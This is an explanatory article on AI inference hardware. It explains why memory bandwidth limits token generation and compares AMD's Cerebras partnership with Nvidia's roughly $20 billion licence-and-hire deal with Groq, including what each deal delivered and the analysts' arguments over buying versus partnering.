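# AMD's Cerebras partnership and Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal: partnering for fast AI inference or buying it

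## How AI models generate text and why memory speed matters

In December 2025 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to pay the startup Groq a reported $20 billion to license its technology and hire most of its team. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes the deal as almost an acquisition. AMD, Nvidia's smaller rival, pursued the same market through a partnership, announcing a joint service with the startup Cerebras on July 23, 2026, according to eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips*. Groq and Cerebras both design chips around a very fast and very scarce kind of memory, and the value of that memory depends on how a language model produces text.

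### One request, step by step

Inference means running a trained model. A model reads and writes text as tokens, each about a short word or part of one. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, or parameters, which are fixed numbers that it multiplies its input by. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes today's models as stacks of identical layers with two parts each. The attention part compares a token with the tokens before it and gathers relevant information from them. The feed-forward network, or FFN, then processes each token separately and typically holds about two thirds of the weights.

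When a programmer sends a coding assistant 32,000 tokens of code and asks for a bug fix, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a stage called prefill. The chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic units stay busy and computing power limits the speed. Every attention layer also produces two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value contains the information it passes on to them. The system stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

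The second stage, decode, writes the answer. The model produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again for the next, since each token depends on those before it. A 2,000-token answer therefore takes about 2,000 passes through the model. In every pass, the chip fetches the weights and the KV cache again but does very little arithmetic with them. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, point out that prefill resembles training, the job chip makers mostly built their processors for, but decode does not. They say that no GPU or equivalent Google chip was originally designed for inference alone.

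The KV cache grows with every token, and its size varies enormously between models. For one user, with numbers stored at 16 bits, Patel and Singh give it as

2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (attention runs several comparisons side by side), d the length of each list and n the number of tokens. The first 2 stands for keys and values, the last for two bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and lists of 128 numbers, which comes to about 328 kilobytes per token, or 10.7 GB for the programmer's request. At 128,000 tokens it reaches 42.9 GB, next to 140 GB of weights. Model designers have worked hard to shrink this. DeepSeek R1, which stores a compressed version, needs only about 1 GB per user at the same 32,000 tokens, according to *BOOST* (2026), although its weights take 670 GB. Some newer models go further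 and let most layers look back over a fixed amount of state. In Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra only 12 of 108 layers still attend to the full text, as Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, note.

Many large models also replace the single FFN in a layer with a collection of smaller ones called experts, 256 of them in DeepSeek-V3. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router picks a few experts for each token and leaves the others idle. All the weights have to be in memory because the next token may use any of the experts, so the model's total size determines how much memory the system needs. Only the active weights, those of the chosen experts and the shared parts, have to move to the arithmetic units for a given token, so their size determines how fast that memory has to be.

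Providers usually group several users' requests into a batch and generate one token for each user in every pass. The chip then reads the FFN weights once for the whole batch, so it does more arithmetic for each byte it fetches. Tschand and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, put the FFN's ratio at 2B/p operations per byte, where B is the number of users and p is the number of bytes per weight. Arithmetic and memory reads take equally long at 758 operations per byte on Nvidia's Rubin GPU and at 8.2 on a Groq-type chip. By that formula, a Rubin GPU would need about 380 users in every batch, at one byte per weight, to keep its arithmetic units fully busy in the FFN. A mixture-of-experts model needs even more, because the users are spread across different experts. Attention gains almost nothing from batching because each user has a separate KV cache, so no batch would be large enough to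 keep the arithmetic units fully busy there.

### The lower bound on decode time

Decode speed has a ceiling that anyone can work out on paper. A chip cannot produce a token faster than it can read the data which that token requires:

time per token ≥ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache) ÷ memory bandwidth

Generating each token with a mixture-of-experts model that has 32 billion active parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, requires reading 16 GB of weights from memory. AMD specifies that its MI455X GPU reads memory at up to 23.3 terabytes per second. At that speed, reading the weights takes 16 ÷ 23,300 seconds, or 0.69 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most about 1,460 tokens per second. Reading a 1 GB KV cache as well lowers that to 1,370. The computation takes far less time. At two operations per parameter, each token needs 64 billion operations, which the same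 GPU could finish in under 2 microseconds at its peak 4-bit rate. Its arithmetic units would therefore spend more than 99% of the time waiting for data.

Spreading the model over several GPUs combines their bandwidth and raises the limit on generation speed, but real systems fall short of that limit. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, a 2026 measurement study, tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. Nvidia's modest L4 card reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the far more powerful H100 reached only 27%. The study attributes the H100's gap to the delay each time the host computer launches a small piece of work on the GPU. Larger models should suffer less, because each pass takes longer and the fixed delays make up a smaller share of it. The result suggests that as memory gets faster, other sources of delay matter more.

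A GPU keeps its weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. SRAM is on the processor chip itself, right beside the arithmetic units, and can be read much faster. Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3) reads its SRAM at 21 petabytes per second. If it held the same 16 GB of active weights, one read would take 0.76 microseconds, which would limit it to 1.3 million tokens per second. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts Cerebras's actual speeds only in the thousands, so reading the weights takes up less than 1% of each step.

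Some of the remaining time goes to arithmetic. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops for the WSE-3, but Xie and colleagues show that this figure assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight operations, and that the rate without skipping is 15.6 petaflops. At that rate the 64 billion operations take about 4 microseconds, five times as long as the reading. But most of the remaining time goes to waiting. When many chips share a layer, each computes part of the result, and they must exchange and add up the parts before any of them can continue. In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia's research arm model decode time as the larger of the memory time and the arithmetic time, plus these delays. They assume three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips take part. In a model with 60 layers, the exchanges take 270 microseconds per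 token, which limits the speed to 3,700 tokens per second even if the memory were infinitely fast. For a single wafer they assume 0.8 microseconds per exchange, which raises the limit to about 6,900.

Studies disagree on whether adding more ordinary GPUs is enough to reach high speeds. *WaferLLM* (2025) argues that thousands of tokens per second would take hundreds of terabytes per second of bandwidth, and that extra GPUs serve more users without making responses faster for any of them. In a performance model by Davies and colleagues, however, going from 8 to 128 chips with an older generation of HBM raises the speed for one user of Llama 3 70B from 486 to about 2,100 tokens per second, which is 4.3 times the speed for sixteen times the bandwidth. They also find that doubling or quadrupling the bandwidth of their baseline chip helps a great deal, but that further increases help less and less.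 The MI455X already has almost six times the bandwidth of that baseline. The WSE-3 has 900 times the bandwidth of the MI455X, but the gain in speed for users should be smaller than that.

Speculative decoding gets around part of the limit. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the limit applies to each pass rather than each token. Patel and colleagues put the usual yield at 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass on both GPUs and SRAM-based chips.

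### What SRAM costs in capacity

The table compares the memory of the three chips in the two deals. The MI455X is the GPU in AMD's Helios rack. The LP30 is Groq's language processing unit (LPU), and Nvidia puts 256 of them in a rack called the LPX. The capacity and bandwidth figures come from AMD, Nvidia's technical description of the LPX, and Cerebras's prospectus for its share sale (2026). The last two columns are calculated by division. The 500 GB is the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits, excluding any KV cache.

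| Chip | Main memory | Capacity | Bandwidth | Time to read all of it once | Chips needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI455X | HBM4 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s | 18.5 ms | 2 |
| Groq LP30 | SRAM | 0.5 GB | 150 TB/s | 0.0033 ms | 1,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | SRAM | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.0021 ms | 12 |

The WSE-3 in the table is a whole silicon wafer with roughly the area of 54 of the largest ordinary chips, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others. Fifty-four LP30s would hold 27 GB and read it at about 8,000 TB/s, which makes the two designs more similar than they look in the table. Both hold far less data than HBM does. The entire wafer stores little more than the 36 GB in one stack of the previous HBM generation, and the MI455X has twelve stacks of the current one.

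SRAM takes more space per bit than DRAM because each SRAM cell needs six transistors to store one bit, while the DRAM inside an HBM stack needs one transistor and a capacitor. SRAM also sits on the most expensive silicon in the system, where it takes up space that could hold arithmetic circuits. Cerebras devotes half of its wafer to SRAM. The data then hardly has to move, which saves both time and energy. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from off-chip DRAM, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap has not closed much since.

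Ma and Patterson conclude that SRAM alone is insufficient. They write that the idea was plausible when Groq and Cerebras started out about a decade ago, but language models soon outgrew the chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM. Ma and Patterson both work for Google, which designs its own HBM-based chips, but the hardware supports their conclusion. Each Cerebras system comes with a separate server that holds 6 TB for KV caches, and Nvidia says an LPX tray can carry up to 256 GB of ordinary DRAM in addition to its eight LPUs. HBM's price per gigabyte rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025, which narrows the price gap with SRAM somewhat but doesn't change its order of magnitude.

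### Why SRAM has almost stopped shrinking

For decades, each new manufacturing process made transistors smaller, so the same area of chip held more memory, which would have solved the capacity problem. Logic circuits still shrink this way, but SRAM hardly does. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported on a conference at which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, presented its 3-nanometre processes. The standard SRAM cell measured 0.021 square micrometres in both the 5-nanometre process and the main 3-nanometre version, and another 3-nanometre variant shrank it by 5%. TSMC promised that chips as a whole would become 1.6 to 1.7 times as dense.

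Engineers quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* give several physical reasons why SRAM cells are hard to make smaller and faster. The six transistors in a cell must keep the stored bit stable while the chip reads it, but let the bit change when the chip writes a new one. Designers balance the transistors against each other to meet both requirements. As transistors shrink, random differences between them become proportionally larger and upset this balance, so designers can't make the cell as small as the manufacturing process would otherwise allow. Thinner wires also have more resistance, which limits speed.

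Sources disagree on how much the 2-nanometre generation will shrink SRAM. TSMC puts its new cell at about 0.0175 square micrometres, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*. Xie and colleagues expect no shrink, and a Synopsys engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that much of the recent gain comes from the control circuits around the cells. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because even on TSMC's figure a given area would hold only a fifth more memory, compared with gains of 50% to 100% in older generations.

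Cerebras has the most to lose here, and its products show the effect. Its first wafer held 18 GB of SRAM, the second 40 GB and the third 44 GB, even though the third had about 50% more logic transistors than the second. Its newest system, the CS-4 of August 2026, uses the same 5-nanometre wafer at twice the clock speed. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes that this doubles the memory bandwidth but leaves the capacity at 44 GB. Each rack now holds three wafers, with a combined 132 GB of memory and 129.6 petabytes per second of bandwidth, according to Gear Live. Cerebras can therefore still gain speed by using more power, but it needs another way to add capacity. It plans to stack DRAM on a later wafer, the CS-6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, and Patel and colleagues expect a similar layer on the LP40, the next major LPU.

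### Speed for one user against output for all

Two numbers describe how well a system serves a model: interactivity, the tokens per second that one user receives, and throughput, the tokens per second that the system produces for all users. Providers can raise either at the expense of the other, mostly by changing the batch size.

The bound above illustrates this for one MI455X with the same 16 GB of active weights, if each user has a 1 GB KV cache and we ignore the additional experts that a larger batch uses. A single user gets 1,370 tokens per second, which is also the total. With 32 users, the GPU reads 48 GB in each pass. Each user then gets about 485 tokens per second, roughly a third as many as before, but the total rises elevenfold to 15,500. With 128 users, each gets 162 and the total is 20,700. Adding more users raises the total only a little further, to a limit of 23,300, because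 the GPU now spends most of its time reading KV caches, which users don't share.

Running slightly below maximum speed can therefore greatly improve energy efficiency. Davies and colleagues calculate that for Llama 3 70B with short prompts, cutting user speed by less than 10%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, yields nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt. The gain is smaller for larger models and long prompts.

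An SRAM-based chip can hardly make this trade, because the KV caches of a large batch do not fit. After storing 16 GB of weights, the WSE-3 would have room for 28 users at 1 GB each, and the MI455X would have room for more than 400. The same study finds that SRAM-only designs are nearly ten times less cost-effective for the 70B model at low user speeds, where GPUs run large batches. It concludes that DRAM-based machines are the most attractive choice overall because they can work at either end of the speed range. That conclusion is reasonable if a provider can buy only one kind of machine and few customers will pay extra for speed.

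Some customers need fast inference. A coding agent calls its model repeatedly, and each call has to finish before the next can start. Twenty calls of 1,000 tokens each take almost seven minutes at 50 tokens per second, but only 20 seconds at 1,000 tokens per second. Other work, such as summarising documents overnight, can wait. Patel and colleagues argue that Groq's chips on their own are uneconomical for serving tokens at scale, but that very fast tokens can sell at a large premium. If they are right on both points, it makes sense to use SRAM only for the work that needs its speed and GPUs for the rest.

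Prefill and decode are separate stages, so they can run on different machines. Two research systems, Splitwise (2023) and DistServe (2024), did this before either deal so that providers could equip each group of machines for its own task. Ma and Patterson now describe this as common practice, and DeepSeek gave decode ten times as many machines as prefill when it deployed its V3 model. At first both groups usually consisted of GPUs. AMD and Cerebras plan to use a different kind of chip for each stage, with Helios as what AMD calls the "prompt engine" for prefill and Cerebras's wafers for decode.

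Nvidia also splits decode itself, a technique that researchers call attention–FFN disaggregation and that Patel and colleagues trace to two earlier systems, MegaScale-Infer and Step-3. Attention stays on the GPUs, which have room for the growing KV caches, and the FFN, whose size is fixed, moves to the LPUs. This places very different demands on the connection between the chips than splitting prefill from decode, which sends the KV cache across once per request. Intermediate results have to cross twice in every layer for every token.

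## What the four companies agreed and what has been delivered

### Nvidia's agreement with Groq

Nvidia and Groq announced a "non-exclusive licensing agreement" on December 24, 2025. Nvidia took the licence and hired most of Groq's team, but it did not buy any shares in Groq, which remained a separate company. Several large AI companies have used this licence-and-hire structure.

Much of what is known about the terms comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which cites people close to the deal. Groq's chief executive, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra, moved to Nvidia along with about 90% of the staff. Simon Edwards, the chief financial officer, became chief executive of the remaining company. Axios also confirms the price of around $20 billion that other outlets had reported. A few months earlier, investors had put $750 million into Groq at a valuation of nearly $7 billion, so Nvidia paid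 almost three times what they thought the whole company was worth. Groq had raised about $3.3 billion since its founding in 2016.

Most Groq shareholders receive a payment per share based on a $20 billion valuation, although no shares changed hands. They were to get about 85% of the money up front and another 10% in mid-2026, with the rest due at the end of the year.

Employees who moved to Nvidia receive cash for the shares they had already earned. Nvidia replaces their unearned shares with its own stock of equivalent value, delivered on a schedule that gives them a strong reason to stay. About 50 of them receive everything in cash immediately. Employees who stayed at Groq also get money for their earned shares, plus a package that includes a financial interest in the continuing company. Startup employees normally earn no shares until they have worked for a full year, but Groq dropped that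 condition so that recent hires would get something too.

For investors and staff, then, the result is close to an acquisition, but the legal form still matters. Axios describes the deal as one of a series that seem designed to avoid antitrust trouble. A non-exclusive licence also normally leaves the owner free to use its technology and license it to others, so Groq could in principle still offer its chip designs to one of Nvidia's competitors. That right is probably worth much less than it sounds, because the competitor would have to manage without most of the engineers who know the designs.

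Groq kept roughly a tenth of its employees and ownership of its technology, and it has a new chief executive. Axios does not report how much of the $20 billion stayed in the company after the payments to shareholders. Without a large share of that money, Groq would struggle to develop another generation of chips, which takes hundreds of engineers and a lot of money.

### Groq's chip becomes an Nvidia product

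Nvidia presented the LPX, its rack of Groq chips, in March 2026, less than three months after the deal. That is too little time to design a new processor, so Groq's engineers must have done most of the work on the rack's LP30 chip before the agreement. Nvidia's own contribution at that stage was more likely in the rest of the system.

On August 24, eight months after announcing the deal, Nvidia said the LPX was in full production. It sells the LPX rack as an extension of its Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and the two racks share the computation for every layer of a model. Customers who buy the LPX therefore normally buy Nvidia's GPUs as well.

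Nvidia named one customer for the LPX, Nebius, which it called the first AI cloud to adopt the product. Nebius plans to add LPX racks to Token Factory, its service for developers. Nvidia described the benefits in the future tense and gave no start date or number of racks. In the same announcement, Nvidia said that CoreWeave was deploying networking equipment from the Vera Rubin range and that SpaceXAI had chosen the range's Vera processors.

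"Full production" means that Nvidia can manufacture the racks in quantity, not that customers are using them. Nvidia also published a speed result from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so at least one system was working by August. The August announcement is good evidence that Nvidia can build the LPX, but weaker evidence that anyone was yet selling tokens from it.

### AMD's agreement with Cerebras

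AMD and Cerebras announced a "technical partnership" (AMD, 2026) on July 23, 2026, at Advancing AI, AMD's yearly event. They agreed to combine AMD's Helios racks for prefill with Cerebras's wafers for decode in a single service. Each Helios rack contains 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 AMD server processors, plus networking and AMD's software.

Cerebras plans to install the racks in its own data centres. The companies expected to offer the joint service from the second half of 2026, first through Cerebras Cloud, where developers pay to use models that Cerebras runs for them. Customers should later be able to combine the two kinds of machine in their own facilities. A few days after the announcement, Cerebras's marketing chief, Julie Choi, gave a slightly firmer schedule in an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026). She said that before the end of the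 year, Helios would arrive in Cerebras's data centres and the two companies would start joint sales efforts.

These are all plans. Both companies attached the usual legal warning that actual results may differ, and the headline figure of up to five times as many tokens per second per watt came from modelling rather than a working system.

The announcement leaves out most of what one would want to know about a commercial agreement:

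- **Price.** AMD and Cerebras did not say what the racks cost, whether Cerebras is buying or leasing them, or how the companies divide the income from the joint service.
- **Volume.** They gave no number of racks, GPUs or megawatts.
- **Exclusivity.** They did not say whether Cerebras may offer the same service with other companies' GPUs, or whether AMD may work with other makers of SRAM-based chips.
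- **Duration.** They set no end date and no minimum term.

The missing volume is probably the most important of these. A handful of racks would make this a demonstration project, while several hundred would make Cerebras a significant AMD customer. AMD's accounts are unlikely to show which it is, because a small order from Cerebras would not be noticeable in a data-centre business that had record revenue of $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

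The announcement also mentions no licence, no transfer of staff and no payment from AMD to Cerebras. If either company is paying the other, it is most likely Cerebras, since it needs the racks. Nvidia paid for Groq's technology and can now build it into its own products. AMD appears to have gained a customer and a partner, while Cerebras keeps its chips, engineers and cloud service.

AMD and Cerebras reportedly had earlier ties. Cerebras's systems are said to contain AMD processors and parts from Xilinx, a chip maker that AMD bought in 2022, and AMD reportedly took part in Cerebras's February 2026 funding round. The July announcement doesn't mention these ties, so it doesn't confirm that AMD owns a stake in Cerebras or how much it might have invested. A stake would let AMD profit if Cerebras does well, but a small one would not by itself give AMD any right to Cerebras's technology.

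### Whether the joint service is running

AMD GPUs and Cerebras wafers have been serving customers together since at least mid-November 2026. It is not clear whether the GPUs are in Helios racks, as the companies promised in July.

The main evidence comes from Cerebras. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that the combination is "now in production" on the company's cloud, where AMD Instinct GPUs process the prompts and CS-3 systems, the machines built around the WSE-3, generate the responses. The post includes about four hours of measurements from November 14, when Cerebras switched the new arrangement on for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They come from a shared endpoint, an address that many customers send requests to, so they appear to reflect real traffic. They are much stronger evidence than the modelling in July, but they cover only one model.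 The Kimi model assumed in the July modelling has a trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-OSS-120B.

Instinct is the brand name for all of AMD's data-centre GPUs, including older ones that companies install in ordinary servers, so Talpade's description would fit those as well as it fits the MI455X. In early November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told financial analysts that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter, according to 杨 (2026), in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*. She said the first Helios racks were running at customers such as Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. She did not name Cerebras, which may still have had racks by then because the list was not meant to be complete, but much larger companies were clearly among the first to receive them.

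Su expected Helios deployments to rise significantly in the fourth quarter, when Lenovo, HPE, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers were due to begin deliveries. Perhaps Cerebras launched the service on the AMD GPUs it could get and will move to Helios as racks become available. If so, the companies kept to their schedule for the service but may still miss it for the hardware. As of early December, there is no clear confirmation that Helios racks are working in Cerebras's data centres.

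Less than four months passed between the July announcement and the production service, compared with eight months between Nvidia's deal and full production of the LPX. But Nvidia had to bring a new chip and a new rack into mass production, while Cerebras connected GPUs to a machine it had been selling since 2024. Both projects also began an unknown amount of time before their announcements, so the comparison doesn't show that partnering is twice as fast.

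Talpade writes that Cerebras intends to use the split arrangement across hundreds of megawatts, in its own cloud and at partners' sites, by the end of 2027. Cerebras gives partners a reference design for connecting the machines and lets them choose the chips for prefill, so they do not have to use AMD's GPUs. They can use all of Cerebras's software or combine just the part that runs decode with their own systems. Amazon Web Services and three smaller companies, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute, have early access.

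### Nvidia's agreement with Cerebras

On December 1, 2026, two weeks after Talpade's post, Cerebras announced a similar partnership with Nvidia, which Nvidia (2026) calls a "multiyear strategic collaboration". Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, which use the GPU generation before Rubin, do the same job as AMD's GPUs, and Cerebras again supplies its CS-3 systems. Nvidia also supplies Dynamo, the software that coordinates the two stages.

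The companies said that the service would be available in Cerebras Cloud before the end of 2026 and that installations in customers' own data centres had already begun. According to Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026), Cerebras was still setting up the cloud version when the service was announced, and the companies named no customers and published no speed for the combination. They plan versions for 2027 with Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks and Cerebras's next two systems, the CS-4 and CS-5. They are also exploring a closer connection through NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies' processors use Nvidia's fast links between chips.

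The companies did not disclose financial terms, according to The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026). AMD and Cerebras did not disclose theirs either, but these companies publicly committed to more, with a term of several years and a list of future products.

Cerebras's shares rose by about 26% that day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026). They had previously fallen to about 46% below the $185 price of the company's public offering in May, which left it with a market value of roughly $24 billion. That is only about a fifth more than Nvidia had paid for a licence to Groq's technology and most of its staff.

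The December agreement also shows that AMD's contract with Cerebras does not prevent Cerebras from offering the same kind of service with GPUs from Nvidia, AMD's main rival. That was one of the questions AMD and Cerebras left open in July. Nvidia now has both its own SRAM-based product and a partnership with the company that makes the best-known alternative to it.

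## The main views on buying versus partnering

Most of the published arguments about buying versus partnering date from before December 2026, when the contrast still looked simple because Nvidia had paid for fast inference technology and AMD had found a partner. One view is that AMD got the same capability without paying to buy it. Nvidia and the analysts at SemiAnalysis argue that the technology was worth owning. There is also a good case that the two deals are too different to compare, though parts of it come from different people.

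### Partnering gets the capability without the bill

TechRadar's *Nvidia paid $20 billion for SRAM decode*, published on July 29, 2026, completes its headline with the words "AMD just partnered for it instead". The article counts access to SRAM technology, without Nvidia's outlay, as AMD's gain from the deal. Together with what the two chief executives have said, the argument runs roughly like this:

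1. Different kinds of inference need different hardware, and GPUs alone serve the most impatient customers badly.
2. One company's GPUs can handle prefill while another company's SRAM-based chips handle decode.
3. Cerebras already makes a suitable chip and wants a partner for prefill.
4. AMD can therefore enter the fast-inference market by supplying GPUs, and keep its money for other things.

Lisa Su argued for the first premise in her July keynote, AMD's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026). She divided inference into work where customers want the most tokens at the lowest cost, work that balances output against response time, and work where every millisecond counts. She said each "requires a different type of compute". She still expects GPUs to make up the vast majority of the accelerator market, which she puts at $1.4 trillion in 2030, because AI algorithms keep changing and programmable chips can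 adapt to them. If she is right, SRAM-based chips serve one segment of the market, and AMD has less reason to spend as much on them as Nvidia did in the Groq deal. Su did not draw that conclusion on stage, but she said that no single company could solve everything.

AMD also had less money to spend. It held $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans): DC to double; 2x+ again by 2027* (2026). It would have had to borrow or issue shares to match Nvidia's payment.

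Andrew Feldman, who runs Cerebras, told investors in August that having GPUs handle prompts while Cerebras wafers generate tokens is a form of specialisation, which he expects in any computing market as it matures (Zhitong Finance, *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*). In his view, GPU makers get into a market they can't serve on their own, and Cerebras reaches customers who care more about price, because a wafer that no longer handles prompts can generate more tokens. Cerebras badly needed more output from each machine because it had about $25 billion of contracted work to deliver and too little data-centre space.

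Feldman added that the arrangement works best when the operator knows the traffic pattern. That is probably because the operator has to decide in advance how many machines of each kind to install. If customers start sending longer prompts and asking for shorter answers, the wafers will sit idle at times while the GPUs process the prompts.

TechRadar's main reservation about its own framing, among several, concerns the modelled fivefold gain in tokens per second per watt. The baseline was a Cerebras system working alone, though Julie Choi of Cerebras told SiliconANGLE that "one plus one equals five X", and the accompanying article describes the gain as an improvement over "existing solutions". As TechRadar points out, the figure doesn't include a comparison with Nvidia's racks, so a buyer can't use it to judge which company's system is more efficient.

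TechRadar also questions the choice of model. Kimi 2.6 fills about a dozen wafers, while one Helios rack could hold about sixty copies of it. TechRadar concludes that AMD and Cerebras picked a model close to the worst case for wafers alone, and that a small model would make wafers alone look better. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the joint system spares the wafers the work of prefill but still needs them to store all the weights for decode.

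The other reservations are financial. Investors already worry about circular financing, in which a chip maker funds the customers who buy its chips. TechRadar notes that AMD has tied hardware sales to stakes in AI companies before, most recently with Anthropic, and that the Cerebras announcement gives no financial terms. If AMD is helping to pay for the racks, the partnership costs more than it appears to.

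TechRadar also suspects that Cerebras needed the deal more than AMD did. Cerebras's shares had fallen from $311 on their first day of trading in May to about $227 by late June, while AMD's had more than doubled since January. That would normally give AMD the stronger bargaining position, but its advantage is probably smaller now that Cerebras has signed with Nvidia as well.

### Ownership was worth the money

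The case for Nvidia's route starts from the value of speed and then adds a claim about how companies achieve it:

1. Some customers will pay far more for faster tokens, so a chip maker without a fast product misses a very profitable market.
2. The best systems come from designing the chips, network and software together.
3. A company can do this fully only if it controls all the parts.
4. By taking Groq's technology and its engineers in one step, Nvidia gained that control years sooner than it could have built a similar chip itself.

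SemiAnalysis's support for the first premise is notable because the firm used to believe the opposite. Xie and colleagues call their firm a long-standing "SRAM machine hater" and say the Groq deal changed this. They think Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, clearly saw at least $20 billion of value in Groq and was proved right within a couple of months, when demand for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, took off.

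Part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is its own spending. The fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price for at most 2.5 times the speed, yet it accounted for 80% of the firm's AI budget in April 2026. Many of its engineers refused to move to Opus 4.7, a newer and better model, because it had no fast mode. With an AI bill that peaked at a rate of $10 million a year, SemiAnalysis is hardly a typical customer, but its experience supports the case for SRAM-based chips in general, including the wafers made by Cerebras, AMD's partner. The case for buying over partnering also depends on the argument about design.

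Nvidia calls its approach "extreme codesign". In its August announcement of the LPX, it argued that large performance gains come from designing all the layers of a system together, not from improving the components separately. Its main example is splitting every layer of the model between Rubin GPUs and Groq's LPUs, where even a small delay in the connection slows the whole answer. A company that controls both chips, the network between them and the scheduling software can work on reducing that delay in each of them.

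Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, makes a broader version of the argument in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*. He says the biggest gains in AI come from optimising the model, the software and the silicon together, so that separate doublings multiply to a factor of 100 (which would take almost seven doublings).

AMD can't do this even within its own rack, according to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026). Helios connects its 72 GPUs through switches that AMD buys from Broadcom. Each switch has 512 lanes, but the rack uses only 432 because Broadcom did not design the switch for 72 GPUs. Nvidia designed its own switch for a rack of that size and wastes no lanes. A joint service with Cerebras adds another company's chips, connections and software. Shan and colleagues also expect systems that divide inference between different machines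 to become Nvidia's next moat, an advantage that competitors find hard to copy.

Patel and colleagues argue for the fourth premise by stressing how fast the deal was. Nvidia got Groq's people and designs immediately, whereas an ordinary acquisition would have taken much longer to close and, they think, would probably have failed a competition review. They also see a supply advantage. Samsung makes the LP30 and the chip needs no HBM, so Nvidia can sell LPUs without using the scarce TSMC capacity and memory that its GPUs depend on.

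They also report that Nvidia had no part in designing the LP30, which weakens the codesign argument for now. A minor update, the LP35, will support Nvidia's 4-bit number format. They expect the LP40, which will use Nvidia's own chip-to-chip links, to be the first LPU that Nvidia designs closely with its GPUs. Most of the benefit of joint chip design is therefore still to come, and so far Nvidia has mainly codesigned the system around Groq's chip.

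Whether codesign requires ownership is also debatable. At AMD's event, Santosh Janardhan of Meta, a large AMD customer, said that engineers from both companies had sat in the same room to design for the MI450 generation, which includes the MI455X. Patel's own example in the podcast is DeepSeek, which shaped the experts in its model to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, though neither company owns the other. The third premise is probably too strong. A more defensible version is that partners can design together, but do it more slowly and stop when their interests diverge.

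### The deals are not comparable

There are reasons on both AMD's side and Nvidia's to doubt that the two companies wanted the same thing. Asking which of them made the better deal assumes that they did.

The first doubt about AMD is that Cerebras, rather than AMD, seems to have sought the partnership. ServeTheHome's *AMD Advancing AI 2026 Keynote Live Coverage* (2026) commented that it sounded much like Nvidia's pairing with Groq, except that Cerebras was driving it instead of the big chip maker. Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman likewise said on stage that his company had "sought a partnership that could extend our capabilities and our footprint", and it was already buying AMD processors. TechRadar, despite its headline, also refers to Cerebras as one of AMD's prospective customers.

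AMD shared its role with Amazon Web Services, which Feldman told investors in August was already a partner with its own Trainium chips. He also said the split should work with any GPU. Cerebras (2026) named both AMD and AWS in the headlines of its quarterly results. When an analyst asked Su how AMD's revenue from fast inference would grow, she gave no figure and spoke of an open ecosystem, according to Dolphin Research.

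AMD appears to have obtained no SRAM technology, though none of these people says so outright. The evidence is that the July announcement mentions no licence and that Cerebras was free to sign a similar agreement with Nvidia in December. If this inference is correct, AMD was mainly the seller in its deal, whereas Nvidia was the buyer, so AMD did not save $20 billion by partnering. Shan and colleagues nevertheless call AMD's strategy "somewhat similar" to Nvidia's, which is reasonable from a customer's point of view, since both companies now offer GPUs combined with SRAM-based chips.

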